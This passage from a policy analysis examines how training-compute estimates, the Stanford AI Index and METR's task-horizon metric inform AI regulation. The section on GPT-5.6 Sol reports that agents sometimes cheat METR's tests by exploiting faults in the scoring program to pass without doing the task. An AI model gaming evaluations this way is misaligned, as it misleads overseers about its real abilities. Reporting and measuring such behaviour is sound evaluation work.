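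Epoch AI has since published its funders and clients, and it promises to disclose any industry sponsorship or data access. It says it seeks full editorial independence. It continued to work with OpenAI, which commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, and Epoch AI kept 20 of them private. If a model did much worse on the private problems than on the others, that would raise the suspicion that its developer had trained on the others.

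The dispute was about a benchmark and doesn't show that any compute estimate is wrong. But a company with a model near a threshold would benefit from a low estimate, and Epoch takes money from several companies that have been in that position. The best safeguard is that Epoch publishes its data for free, with notes on individual estimates, so others can redo the calculations. This works well for Llama 3.1 405B, but much less well for a model whose developer has published nothing about it.

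### Falling disclosure

Developers were already publishing less by 2023, when Epoch knew the training compute of only 44 of that year's 70 notable base models. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had given detailed information about its training methods or use of compute.

Since then, almost no public estimates of training compute have appeared for the leading closed models. Epoch AI still names Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but no public estimate has turned up for any closed frontier model of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a September 2026 study of how quickly GPT-5.6 and Claude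 Opus 5 respond to long texts, but its other work from that year is mostly about chips, spending and data centres.

This makes Epoch's forecast hard to check. There may well be 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but outsiders can't count them if their developers publish nothing. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, and there is no public figure to test that against.

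Epoch AI has responded partly by measuring companies instead of models. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, using company disclosures, financial filings and Epoch's data-centre research. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, had about 615,000. Only OpenAI had published its capacity over several years.

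These estimates can't replace figures for individual models. At a third of its rated speed, SpaceXAI's capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about six days, and OpenAI's in two. All five companies could easily train models above the American threshold, but capacity doesn't show which of their models are above it. Developers also use much of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments.

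Epoch's other response is a capabilities index, launched in October 2025, which combines at least four benchmark scores for each model. Epoch can calculate it without any information from the developer about training, but regulators can't use it to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold set in FLOP.

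## The Stanford AI Index in legislatures and government reports

Epoch's list of notable models also reaches the public through the Stanford AI Index, which charts it by country. The free annual report also covers AI research, investment, jobs, law and public opinion.

### Origins and steering committee

The Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a plan to assess AI and its effects on society periodically for a century. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, date the study's launch to December 2014. The study's first report, in September 2016, was an expert panel's essay on how AI might affect eight areas of city life by 2030. The Index added yearly data, starting in November 2017, with the computer scientist Yoav Shoham as founding director.

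The Index now belongs to the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, came out in April 2026. It lists a steering committee of 18 people, mostly academics, co-chaired by Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California. Quartz names Google and OpenAI among the report's supporting partners.

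### How a chapter is assembled

HAI's staff collect some of the data themselves, but many of the best-known charts use figures from outside suppliers:

| Supplier | What it provides | How it gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| Quid | Investment and newly funded companies | Keyword searches of over 8 million company profiles |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | A list that its staff compile by hand |
| McKinsey | Use of AI by organisations | An online survey of 1,993 people |
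| LinkedIn | AI skills, hiring and migration | Members' own profiles |
| Lightcast | Demand for AI skills | Job advertisements from over 51,000 websites |
| Digital Policy Alert | National AI laws | Automated searches of legislative websites |

The staff and outside contributors then choose the charts and write the accompanying text. Stanford HAI publishes the charts and public data for anyone to reuse, along with an appendix on methods.

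What a chart can show depends largely on the data supplier's methods. For example, the 2026 edition reports that 88% of organisations use AI, a figure from McKinsey's survey, in which 38% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. A legislator who quoted 88% as the share of all businesses using AI would probably be overstating that share by a lot.

### Private investment by country

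According to Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Quid finds these companies by searching their descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The published method has no step to separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business, so presumably the whole investment counts.

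The chart leaves out companies' spending on their own data centres. It also leaves out acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings, which HAI includes in a wider measure of corporate investment. The wider measure raises the global total for 2025 from $344.7 billion to $581.7 billion.

For China, the most important omission is government money. Chinese authorities invest through "guidance funds", which are meant to earn a return and also serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and warns that private figures alone probably understate China's spending. The American lead depends heavily on which of the Index's figures one compares:

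| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| All private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
| All private AI investment, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 |
| The same, plus the guidance funds | $757.3 billion | $315.8 billion | 2.4 |

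The last row is a rough comparison because the guidance funds cover a different period, some of their money may already be counted in Quid's data, and the American figure leaves out about $20 billion of federal contracts and grants. Still, a fuller count over these years seems very unlikely to come anywhere near 23 to 1.

A single deal can also change the yearly investment figure substantially. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. If Quid counted the whole round, it made up 14% of the American total and was more than three times all private AI investment in China that year.

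### Notable models by country

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK. HAI describes the list as a manual selection and "not a census" of AI models.

A model counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution based there, so a model can count for more than one country. The rule is hard to apply to multinational companies. Google had 12 notable models in 2025 and its main AI lab, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, yet the UK has only one model on the chart. Epoch may be treating the London staff as employees of an American institution. If it counted them under a British one, the UK could well come third.

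Counting smaller and less prominent models also changes the ranking of countries. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) uses Epoch's full database, which includes them. Up to the end of 2025, the database had 1,618 models for the United States, 849 for China, 229 for the UK, 141 for France and 125 for fifth-placed Canada. South Korea ranks third for notable models in 2025 but can rank no higher than sixth in the full database, although part of the difference may come from the longer period covered.

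Comparing one year's edition with the next is even riskier. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count of notable models had doubled from 15 to 30 and that the US count had also grown. Fudan University gives the earlier figures, for 2024, as 40 for the United States and 15 for China. But Stanford HAI writes in the 2026 edition that releases fell in every major region in 2025.

The likely explanation is that Epoch keeps adding older models to its database, so the totals for past years rise after publication. If HAI is right about the fall, the current database must have more than 30 Chinese models and more than 50 American ones for 2024. Legislators could therefore cite the Index to claim either that China's output had doubled or that it had shrunk, but only the second claim would be based on counts from the same version of the database.

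### What is known about its use by governments

Stanford HAI writes that governments around the world rely on the AI Index, and Quartz writes that policymakers cite it widely. United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* recommends it as a rigorous and independent account of the field. None of these descriptions names a hearing, committee report or national strategy, or identifies a figure quoted in one and the argument it supported. They are decent evidence that officials know the Index, but they don't show that any decision depended on it, though the parliamentary record may contain such a case.

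Even a quotation in a committee report would be weak evidence of influence. A figure influences a decision if a different figure would have led to a different decision. An opponent of regulation, for example, can cite the 23-to-1 ratio in private investment to argue that light rules have worked, and a supporter can cite it to argue that the United States is far enough ahead to adopt stricter ones. Each could make the same argument if the ratio were 12 to 1, so citing it would not show that it had shaped their positions.

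People can also use the Index to argue the opposite, that the American lead is fragile, because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. The Next Web contrasted this gap with the huge difference in investment and asked whether the spending was sustaining American leadership at all.

A budget that officials had calculated from an Index figure would be better evidence of influence, as would testimony like Ben Buchanan's about scaling laws and the chip controls.

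Some people who work on the Index are also involved in advising governments. Jack Clark, a longtime member of its steering committee, is listed in the 2026 edition under both Anthropic and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy. Nestor Maslej, one of the Index's researchers, co-wrote a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments. They could easily bring Index figures into official documents, but these connections alone don't show that they did.

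Shared data suppliers cause the same problem as shared reliance on Epoch's estimates. LinkedIn thanks collaborators at the OECD's AI observatory and Stanford for feedback on its methods. If an OECD report and the Index give similar figures for AI talent, both may have taken them from LinkedIn.

### Counting the activity it may encourage

The Index's policy chapter measures how much governments are doing about AI. Earlier editions counted how often legislators mentioned AI in their proceedings. The 2026 chapter omits that count but still counts laws, federal regulations and witnesses at congressional hearings.

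These counts are partly circular. If a senator reads in the Index that interest in AI is growing, quotes this in a speech and calls a hearing, the speech would add to the number of mentions under the older method. The hearing would add several witnesses to the next edition, as further evidence of growing interest. Counts of laws can have a similar effect, because a legislator who sees that other states have acted may feel pressure to pass a bill too.

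The Index probably has a small effect on politicians' attention to AI compared with other influences. The number of witnesses rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and Stanford HAI connects the rise to the spread of generative AI tools from late 2022. ChatGPT explains the rise far better than anyone's reading of the Index. Still, the counts show only that legislators are giving AI more attention, and they can't serve as independent evidence that it deserves more.

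The trend in witness numbers also depends on the starting year. HAI describes a twentyfold increase, from five in 2017 to 102 in 2025, but the 2025 figure is 22% below that of 2023.

### What a count of laws leaves out

Stanford HAI counts 150 state AI laws passed in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. Its staff searched the final text of bills for "artificial intelligence" and added laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a company that follows state legislation. Each law counts once, whether it sets safety duties for the largest developers or covers mental-health chatbots. The total presumably includes Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits the government's power to restrict computing.

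The federal figures have the same problem. HAI counts 58 AI-related regulations in 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. Its examples include the diffusion rule, which the Trump administration abandoned before most of it applied, and Trump's order to remove barriers to American AI. The total is a poor measure of regulatory burden because it counts orders to repeal rules as well as rules.

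The international ranking is even harder to interpret. The United States ranks first in the G20, with 25 AI laws between 2016 and 2025, followed by South Korea with 17. China has one, although its regulators have issued binding rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. The EU has no entry of its own, so the chart does not show the AI Act separately.

HAI warns that the volume of legislation does not measure its significance, because one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. It also warns that it counts an omnibus bill with several AI provisions only once. It says its data on national AI strategies show what governments intend to do, which may differ from what they have done.

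The AI Index also changed how it counts national laws in 2026. An AI agent now searches a fixed set of legislative websites for keywords, and Google's Gemini model classifies each text as an AI law or not. HAI's staff then check every law on the list. This should remove laws that don't belong, but it wouldn't find laws that the agent or Gemini missed. HAI warns that the new figures may not match those in the 2025 edition, so a difference between the two doesn't necessarily mean that any parliament passed more or fewer AI laws.

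### Industry ties, rankings and errors

The most obvious objection to the Index is that AI companies help to produce it. Five of the 18 committee members in 2026 list a company among their affiliations: Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and the bank JPMorgan Chase. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 committee members, two with company affiliations. It lists Clark under the OECD and another international body.

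Stanford HAI calls the Index independent and argues that neutral measurement is needed because organisations with a stake in AI produce so much of the data. This is fair, but some of the Index's own suppliers and committee members also have a stake in AI. Anthropic and Google have an interest in how the report compares models, and McKinsey advises businesses on adopting AI. These interests don't show that anyone has altered a figure. A more realistic worry is that people close to the industry may find investment and model releases more interesting than, for example, the effects of AI on people who never chose to use it.

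Country rankings are open to a different kind of misuse, because most governments can find a chart in which they do well. The United States leads in investment and notable models but ranks 24th in the share of people using generative AI. China leads in publications and patents, South Korea in patents per person, and Switzerland and Singapore in AI researchers per person. HAI also offers an online tool for comparing 36 countries. Any overall ranking would depend on the weight given to each measure, and there is no neutral way to choose those weights.

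The report also contains ordinary mistakes. In the summary of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI writes that the water used to run OpenAI's GPT-4o model for a year may exceed the drinking needs of 1.2 million people, but in the research chapter it gives 12 million. The share of people using generative AI in the United Arab Emirates is 64% in the summary and 54% in the highlights of the economy chapter. Either water figure could be the wrong one, so an official who copied it from the summary could be off by a factor of ten.

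## Task horizons as evidence in government reports

Officials can learn little from a test score if they don't know how hard the questions were, and leading models soon get nearly everything right on most tests. METR's task horizon instead expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study METR's chart of task horizons for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. METR wants policymakers to use its work too. None of the laws described so far mentions a task horizon, so policymakers have used it as evidence.

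### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. These five give an idea of the range:

| Task | Time for a skilled human |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
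| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR first had skilled professionals attempt the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. If several people succeeded, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Researchers themselves estimated how long 21 of the tasks would take. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

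The next step was to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. (METR uses natural logarithms, which only changes the units of b.)

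Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. Raising its chance of success to 80% requires halving the task length about 2.3 times (ln 4 ÷ 0.6), so its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Its chance of success on a two-hour task is 35%. The same curve implies a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, although METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence. The slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

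OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a task horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model, released in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. In the trend that best fits the models' horizons and release dates, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and an AI agent that succeeds at such a task is usually several times faster than the human. Running all night on a ten-minute job would not lengthen an agent's horizon. Neither would solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row, because METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

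The 50% success rate used to define a task horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Task horizons also compare AI with a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. On tasks from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's regular maintainers. A task rated at two hours could therefore take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes. This matters to officials who want to know which jobs AI could take over, because most workers already know their jobs.

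### METR's comment on the AI Action Plan

METR cited the trend to the US government before publishing the paper. In March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting public comments for its AI Action Plan. METR wrote in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March, that the horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. It added that AI systems would handle month-long tasks within five years if the trend continued.

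The arithmetic is consistent with the paper. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 8.4 doublings from 30 minutes. At 207 days per doubling, that takes 4.8 years. But METR described the research as forthcoming, so officials couldn't yet check the data.

The first of METR's three reasons for its recommendations was that AI systems were rapidly getting better at working independently, and it cited the trend as evidence. METR wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the writing of standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, including autonomy on long tasks. It also asked the government to measure how far AI was automating research at the leading developers, and to prepare rules that would apply above certain levels of scale or capability. The recommendations did not name a task horizon at which any duty should begin.

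METR's comment defined the horizon correctly but introduced the subject by warning of systems that pursue goals "over long timespans without human intervention". A hurried reader could easily conclude that models were already working unsupervised for half an hour. The trend also supports only part of the warning, because it shows that models complete longer software tasks but not that they will pursue goals of their own. METR gave separate evidence for that claim.

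The comment is good evidence of what METR wanted officials to conclude. It doesn't show that anyone in the government changed their mind.

### Official reports and AI 2027

The first International AI Safety Report came out before METR's paper, so it couldn't have used the paper's trend. METR cited the report in its own comment to support the point that developers were using AI to build AI faster and that few people had studied how this affected the pace of progress.

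The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used METR's 80% horizon in a May 2026 post on how fast autonomous hacking ability was advancing. It estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. The estimate was based on METR's results, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The institute also developed Inspect, the open-source software METR now uses to run its tests.

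The trend reached a wider audience in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that the group has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a chart accompanying the scenario projected that models would complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. The group has since revised its forecasts.

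AI 2027 may have carried such trends to senior American politicians. Vice President JD Vance indicated in a New York Times interview in May 2025 that he had read it. But the scenario is mainly a story about companies and governments, and the trends may not be what he remembered from it. The administration's later order on frontier models relies on a classified cyber test, not on task horizons.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest to proposing a binding use of task horizons. It argues that the law should require AI labs to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's own indicators include how often agents complete research tasks of different lengths. Such a law would make companies publish something close to a task horizon, but it would not have to impose any further duty based on the result.

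### Software tasks and the choice of 50%

Officials often want to know about AI's effect on the whole economy, but METR mostly tests software work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Success rates also vary within AI research. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

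Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived even as software work. The agents don't have to work with anyone else, rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and seldom face serious consequences for a mistake. He also argues that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased group of people. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work. It scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. The similar rate is a fair answer to the claim that progress is confined to tidy problems, but even METR's messier tasks are scored automatically.

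In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, complains that 50% is a low bar. He argues that the models' main weakness is unreliability, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

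The relevant success rate depends on the question. A company that wants to replace an accountant needs far more than 50%. A criminal trying to break into a network may need only one success, and five independent attempts at 50% each would give a 97% chance of at least one. But real attempts aren't fully independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would have helped little with those.

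### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR can estimate a model's task horizon accurately only if its test suite contains both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR used estimates of how long the other 26 take.

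A month later METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR responded to the excitement by writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability.

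METR also found a mistake in its own calculation. Until 3 March 2026, its software penalised steep slopes when it fitted the curves, which made them slightly too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. An official who quoted a figure in February would have overstated the horizon, but by much less than the uncertainty METR had already published.

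After the correction, METR tried other reasonable ways to do the calculation. Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was particularly sensitive to them:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use a different curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
| Allow for errors in the human times | Leading models fall by perhaps 30%, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
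| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10% to 15% |
| Pretend that Opus 4.6 never failed a task under 15 minutes | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 hours |

In the last result, giving the model extra successes counterintuitively lowers its 50% horizon. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve. Without them, the curve can stay high for short tasks and then drop more steeply, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

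Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so the published figures for the strongest models were probably somewhat high. METR notes that reasonable alternatives generally stay within the published interval, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours offers little reassurance to someone who needs a single number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, describes the whole success curve as a more complete summary than the 50% horizon. A government report could print success rates for several task lengths in the same space as a single horizon.

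### GPT-5.6 Sol and the November update

In June 2026, METR's task-horizon result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR's reviewers look for such runs and can change their scores. The lower figure presumably counts cheating as failure and the higher one counts it as success.

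The two figures are about 4.6 doublings apart. That is 2.6 years of progress at 207 days per doubling, or more than 13 months at the 89 days that METR measured for models since 2024. The higher figure also goes far beyond the evidence, because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. An official could have used the same test of the same model to argue that progress had stalled or that it had sped up sharply.

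In August, METR's web page listed no task horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Its latest entry, from 8 May, was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had posted it with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR says it publishes an estimate for a public model once it has one it is confident in, and it cautions readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

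On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers but did worse on tasks that required judgment.

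In one new task, models designed tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to grade. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design could presumably meet the bar without being useful. These tasks come closer to measuring what a government would want to know about automated research, but the results depend on the judgment of METR's own staff, and other graders might disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

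### Testing the reply that the slope matters more

METR's main response to these problems is that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks are too easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth will be the same. Kwa and colleagues argued that even a tenfold error in the horizons would matter little in the long run. At 207 days per doubling, such an error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about 1.9 years.

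The trend in task horizons is reliable only if the error is about the same for old and new models. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The March correction then lowered the estimates for recent models more than those for older ones, which lengthens the doubling time.

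The slope also depends on the starting year. These are METR's January figures, applied to the 5.3-hour horizon it gave Claude Opus 4.5:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

All three slopes support the claim that AI is improving quickly at these tasks. But their forecasts of what a model will handle a year later range from two days of work to more than two weeks, and officials might plan around such forecasts.

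So far, forecasters who relied on the slower trend have underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest task horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she saw it as a sign of faster progress.

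Naam tests the trend against work inside AI companies. He calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap probably comes from the difference between contractors and experienced staff, which alone can be more than tenfold. Naam also had to infer the newest models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. His more important finding is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

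OpenAI's own figures suggest a different result at 50%. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two groups, using the middle of each range, gives roughly:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
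| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The estimate is crude because it fits a curve through two points, and OpenAI's researchers may have given their agents different kinds of work by October. But the pattern fits Naam's finding, and it would mean that agents were getting better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones.

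Kwa and colleagues had found that task horizons doubled at almost the same rate at both success rates, every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%, so officials could reasonably have concluded that the choice of success rate didn't affect the trend. If OpenAI's figures are representative, the choice does affect the trend in real work, and a forecast of when companies can rely on AI without checking its output should not use the 50% trend.

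## Why lawmakers could use these metrics

Governments use chip performance and training compute to determine what companies must do, but officials have only cited task horizons, Epoch's estimates and the AI Index. All five reduce something complicated to simple numbers, so simplicity alone doesn't explain why governments wrote the first two into law.

### The five cases compared

| | Chip performance | Training compute | Epoch AI's data | Stanford AI Index | Task horizons |
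|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Binding | Binding | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential |
| Unit | TPP, and TPP per square millimetre | FLOP | Mostly FLOP | Dollars, models, laws and others | Hours of skilled human work |
| Who produces the number | The chip's maker | The model's developer | A nonprofit | A university, largely from outside suppliers' data | A nonprofit |
| Who can check it | Laboratories that have the chip | Cloud companies that rent out the chips; outsiders if the developer discloses enough | Anyone, for models with published details | Anyone for the charts; only the suppliers for some raw data | Testers with access to the model, though some tasks are private |
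| Known before the event to be regulated | Yes, before export | Yes, as an estimate before training | Rarely | No | Not before training; sometimes before release |
| Firms affected | A few chip makers and their customers | In 2023, none known at 10^26 and a handful at 10^25 | None directly | None directly | None directly |
| Existing legal power that could carry it | Export-control law | The Defense Production Act (US, 2023); elsewhere, new laws | The European Commission's power to designate models | None beyond ordinary budgets and hearings | The Commission's power to add indicators and designate models |

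In both binding cases, the company that has to follow the rule can calculate the number itself before it exports a chip or trains a model, so it knows in advance which duties it will have. Other organisations produce the remaining three metrics, usually after the event a lawmaker would want to regulate.

Epoch's data suggest that who counts a model's training compute matters more than the unit used. A developer's own count of 2 × 10^25 FLOP puts its model in the EU's systemic-risk class. If the same figure were an Epoch estimate, it could be off by a factor of three even with Epoch's best grade, so a company could easily challenge a duty based on it.

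Officials could also regulate chip performance through an existing legal system. The US had licensed computers by speed for 30 years, so they only had to add a new score. The Defense Production Act, a law about supply, was much less suited to regulating training compute. The EU could give task horizons a binding role without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, directs the Commission to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when necessary, and a model's autonomy is already one of the criteria for designating it. A long horizon could help the Commission justify a designation, although METR's wide intervals would give the company grounds to dispute it.

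### Scott and Porter on why states want numbers

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that governments simplify what they govern so that officials can record and control it from a distance. He called this making society legible. In one of his examples, German officials in the late 18th century wanted revenue from timber, so they measured a forest by its yield of wood. Foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that were easy to count and cut. The first plantations did well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had removed much of what kept the soil healthy.

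The chip controls similarly made a chip's score a worse guide to its usefulness for AI, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 around the published limits.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on fixed calculations, even when expert judgement might serve them better, because outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit calculations because rival agencies and private companies kept challenging its water projects. French state engineers had higher standing, so they could rely more on their own judgement.

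Porter's argument fits the EU well. A new office in the Commission has to defend its decisions against some of the world's richest companies, and a published number is easier to defend than an official's opinion. The argument also helps explain why the US could adopt a secret cyber benchmark in 2026. That year's executive order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026), so they have less reason to challenge a test they can't see.

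Scott and Porter explain why officials would want a number, but other numbers were available.

### What the rival explanations predict

Lawmakers may have adopted chip performance and training compute because of the metrics' properties, the influence of well-placed experts, the hurry after ChatGPT, or the industry's acceptance of rules that affected few companies. These explanations make different predictions about metrics that lawmakers could have used as the main trigger but didn't.

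| If this had decided the matter | Parameter counts | Benchmark scores | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the metric | Useful only as a supporting test | Unsuitable for duties that begin before training | Unsuitable for the same reason |
| Well-placed experts | Adopted only with their backing | Adopted only with their backing | Adopted only with their backing |
| Hurry after ChatGPT | As likely as compute | Rejected, because nobody had agreed on the tests | Rejected, because nobody had agreed on a method |
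| Industry acceptance | No clear prediction | Adopted, because Google preferred them | No clear prediction |

Effective compute does not help much in choosing between the explanations, because none of them clearly predicts its adoption. Parameter counts and benchmark scores are more informative.

### Properties of the metric

Officials adopted chip performance and training compute as metrics first and made them more objective later. The first chip rule didn't define an operation, and the Commission published its rules for counting training compute 19 months after negotiators had agreed on the threshold. Officials have also done little to check the compute figures that developers report. This history doesn't match much of the usual case for compute, which is that it is a single number, objective and easy to check, with a natural cut-off. METR's task horizon is also a single number, so that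 feature isn't unique to compute.

There was no natural cut-off either. LawAI points out that AI models don't usually change category at a "talismanic number". The EU set its training compute thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the American states set theirs at 10^26, and the US Commerce Department set its first chip limits to match Nvidia's A100. LawAI still supports thresholds, because they keep a rule narrow and governments manage with equally artificial ones in other fields.

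Early knowledge is a stronger reason. Heim and Koessler made what they call a first-pass ranking of 11 metrics, including these five:

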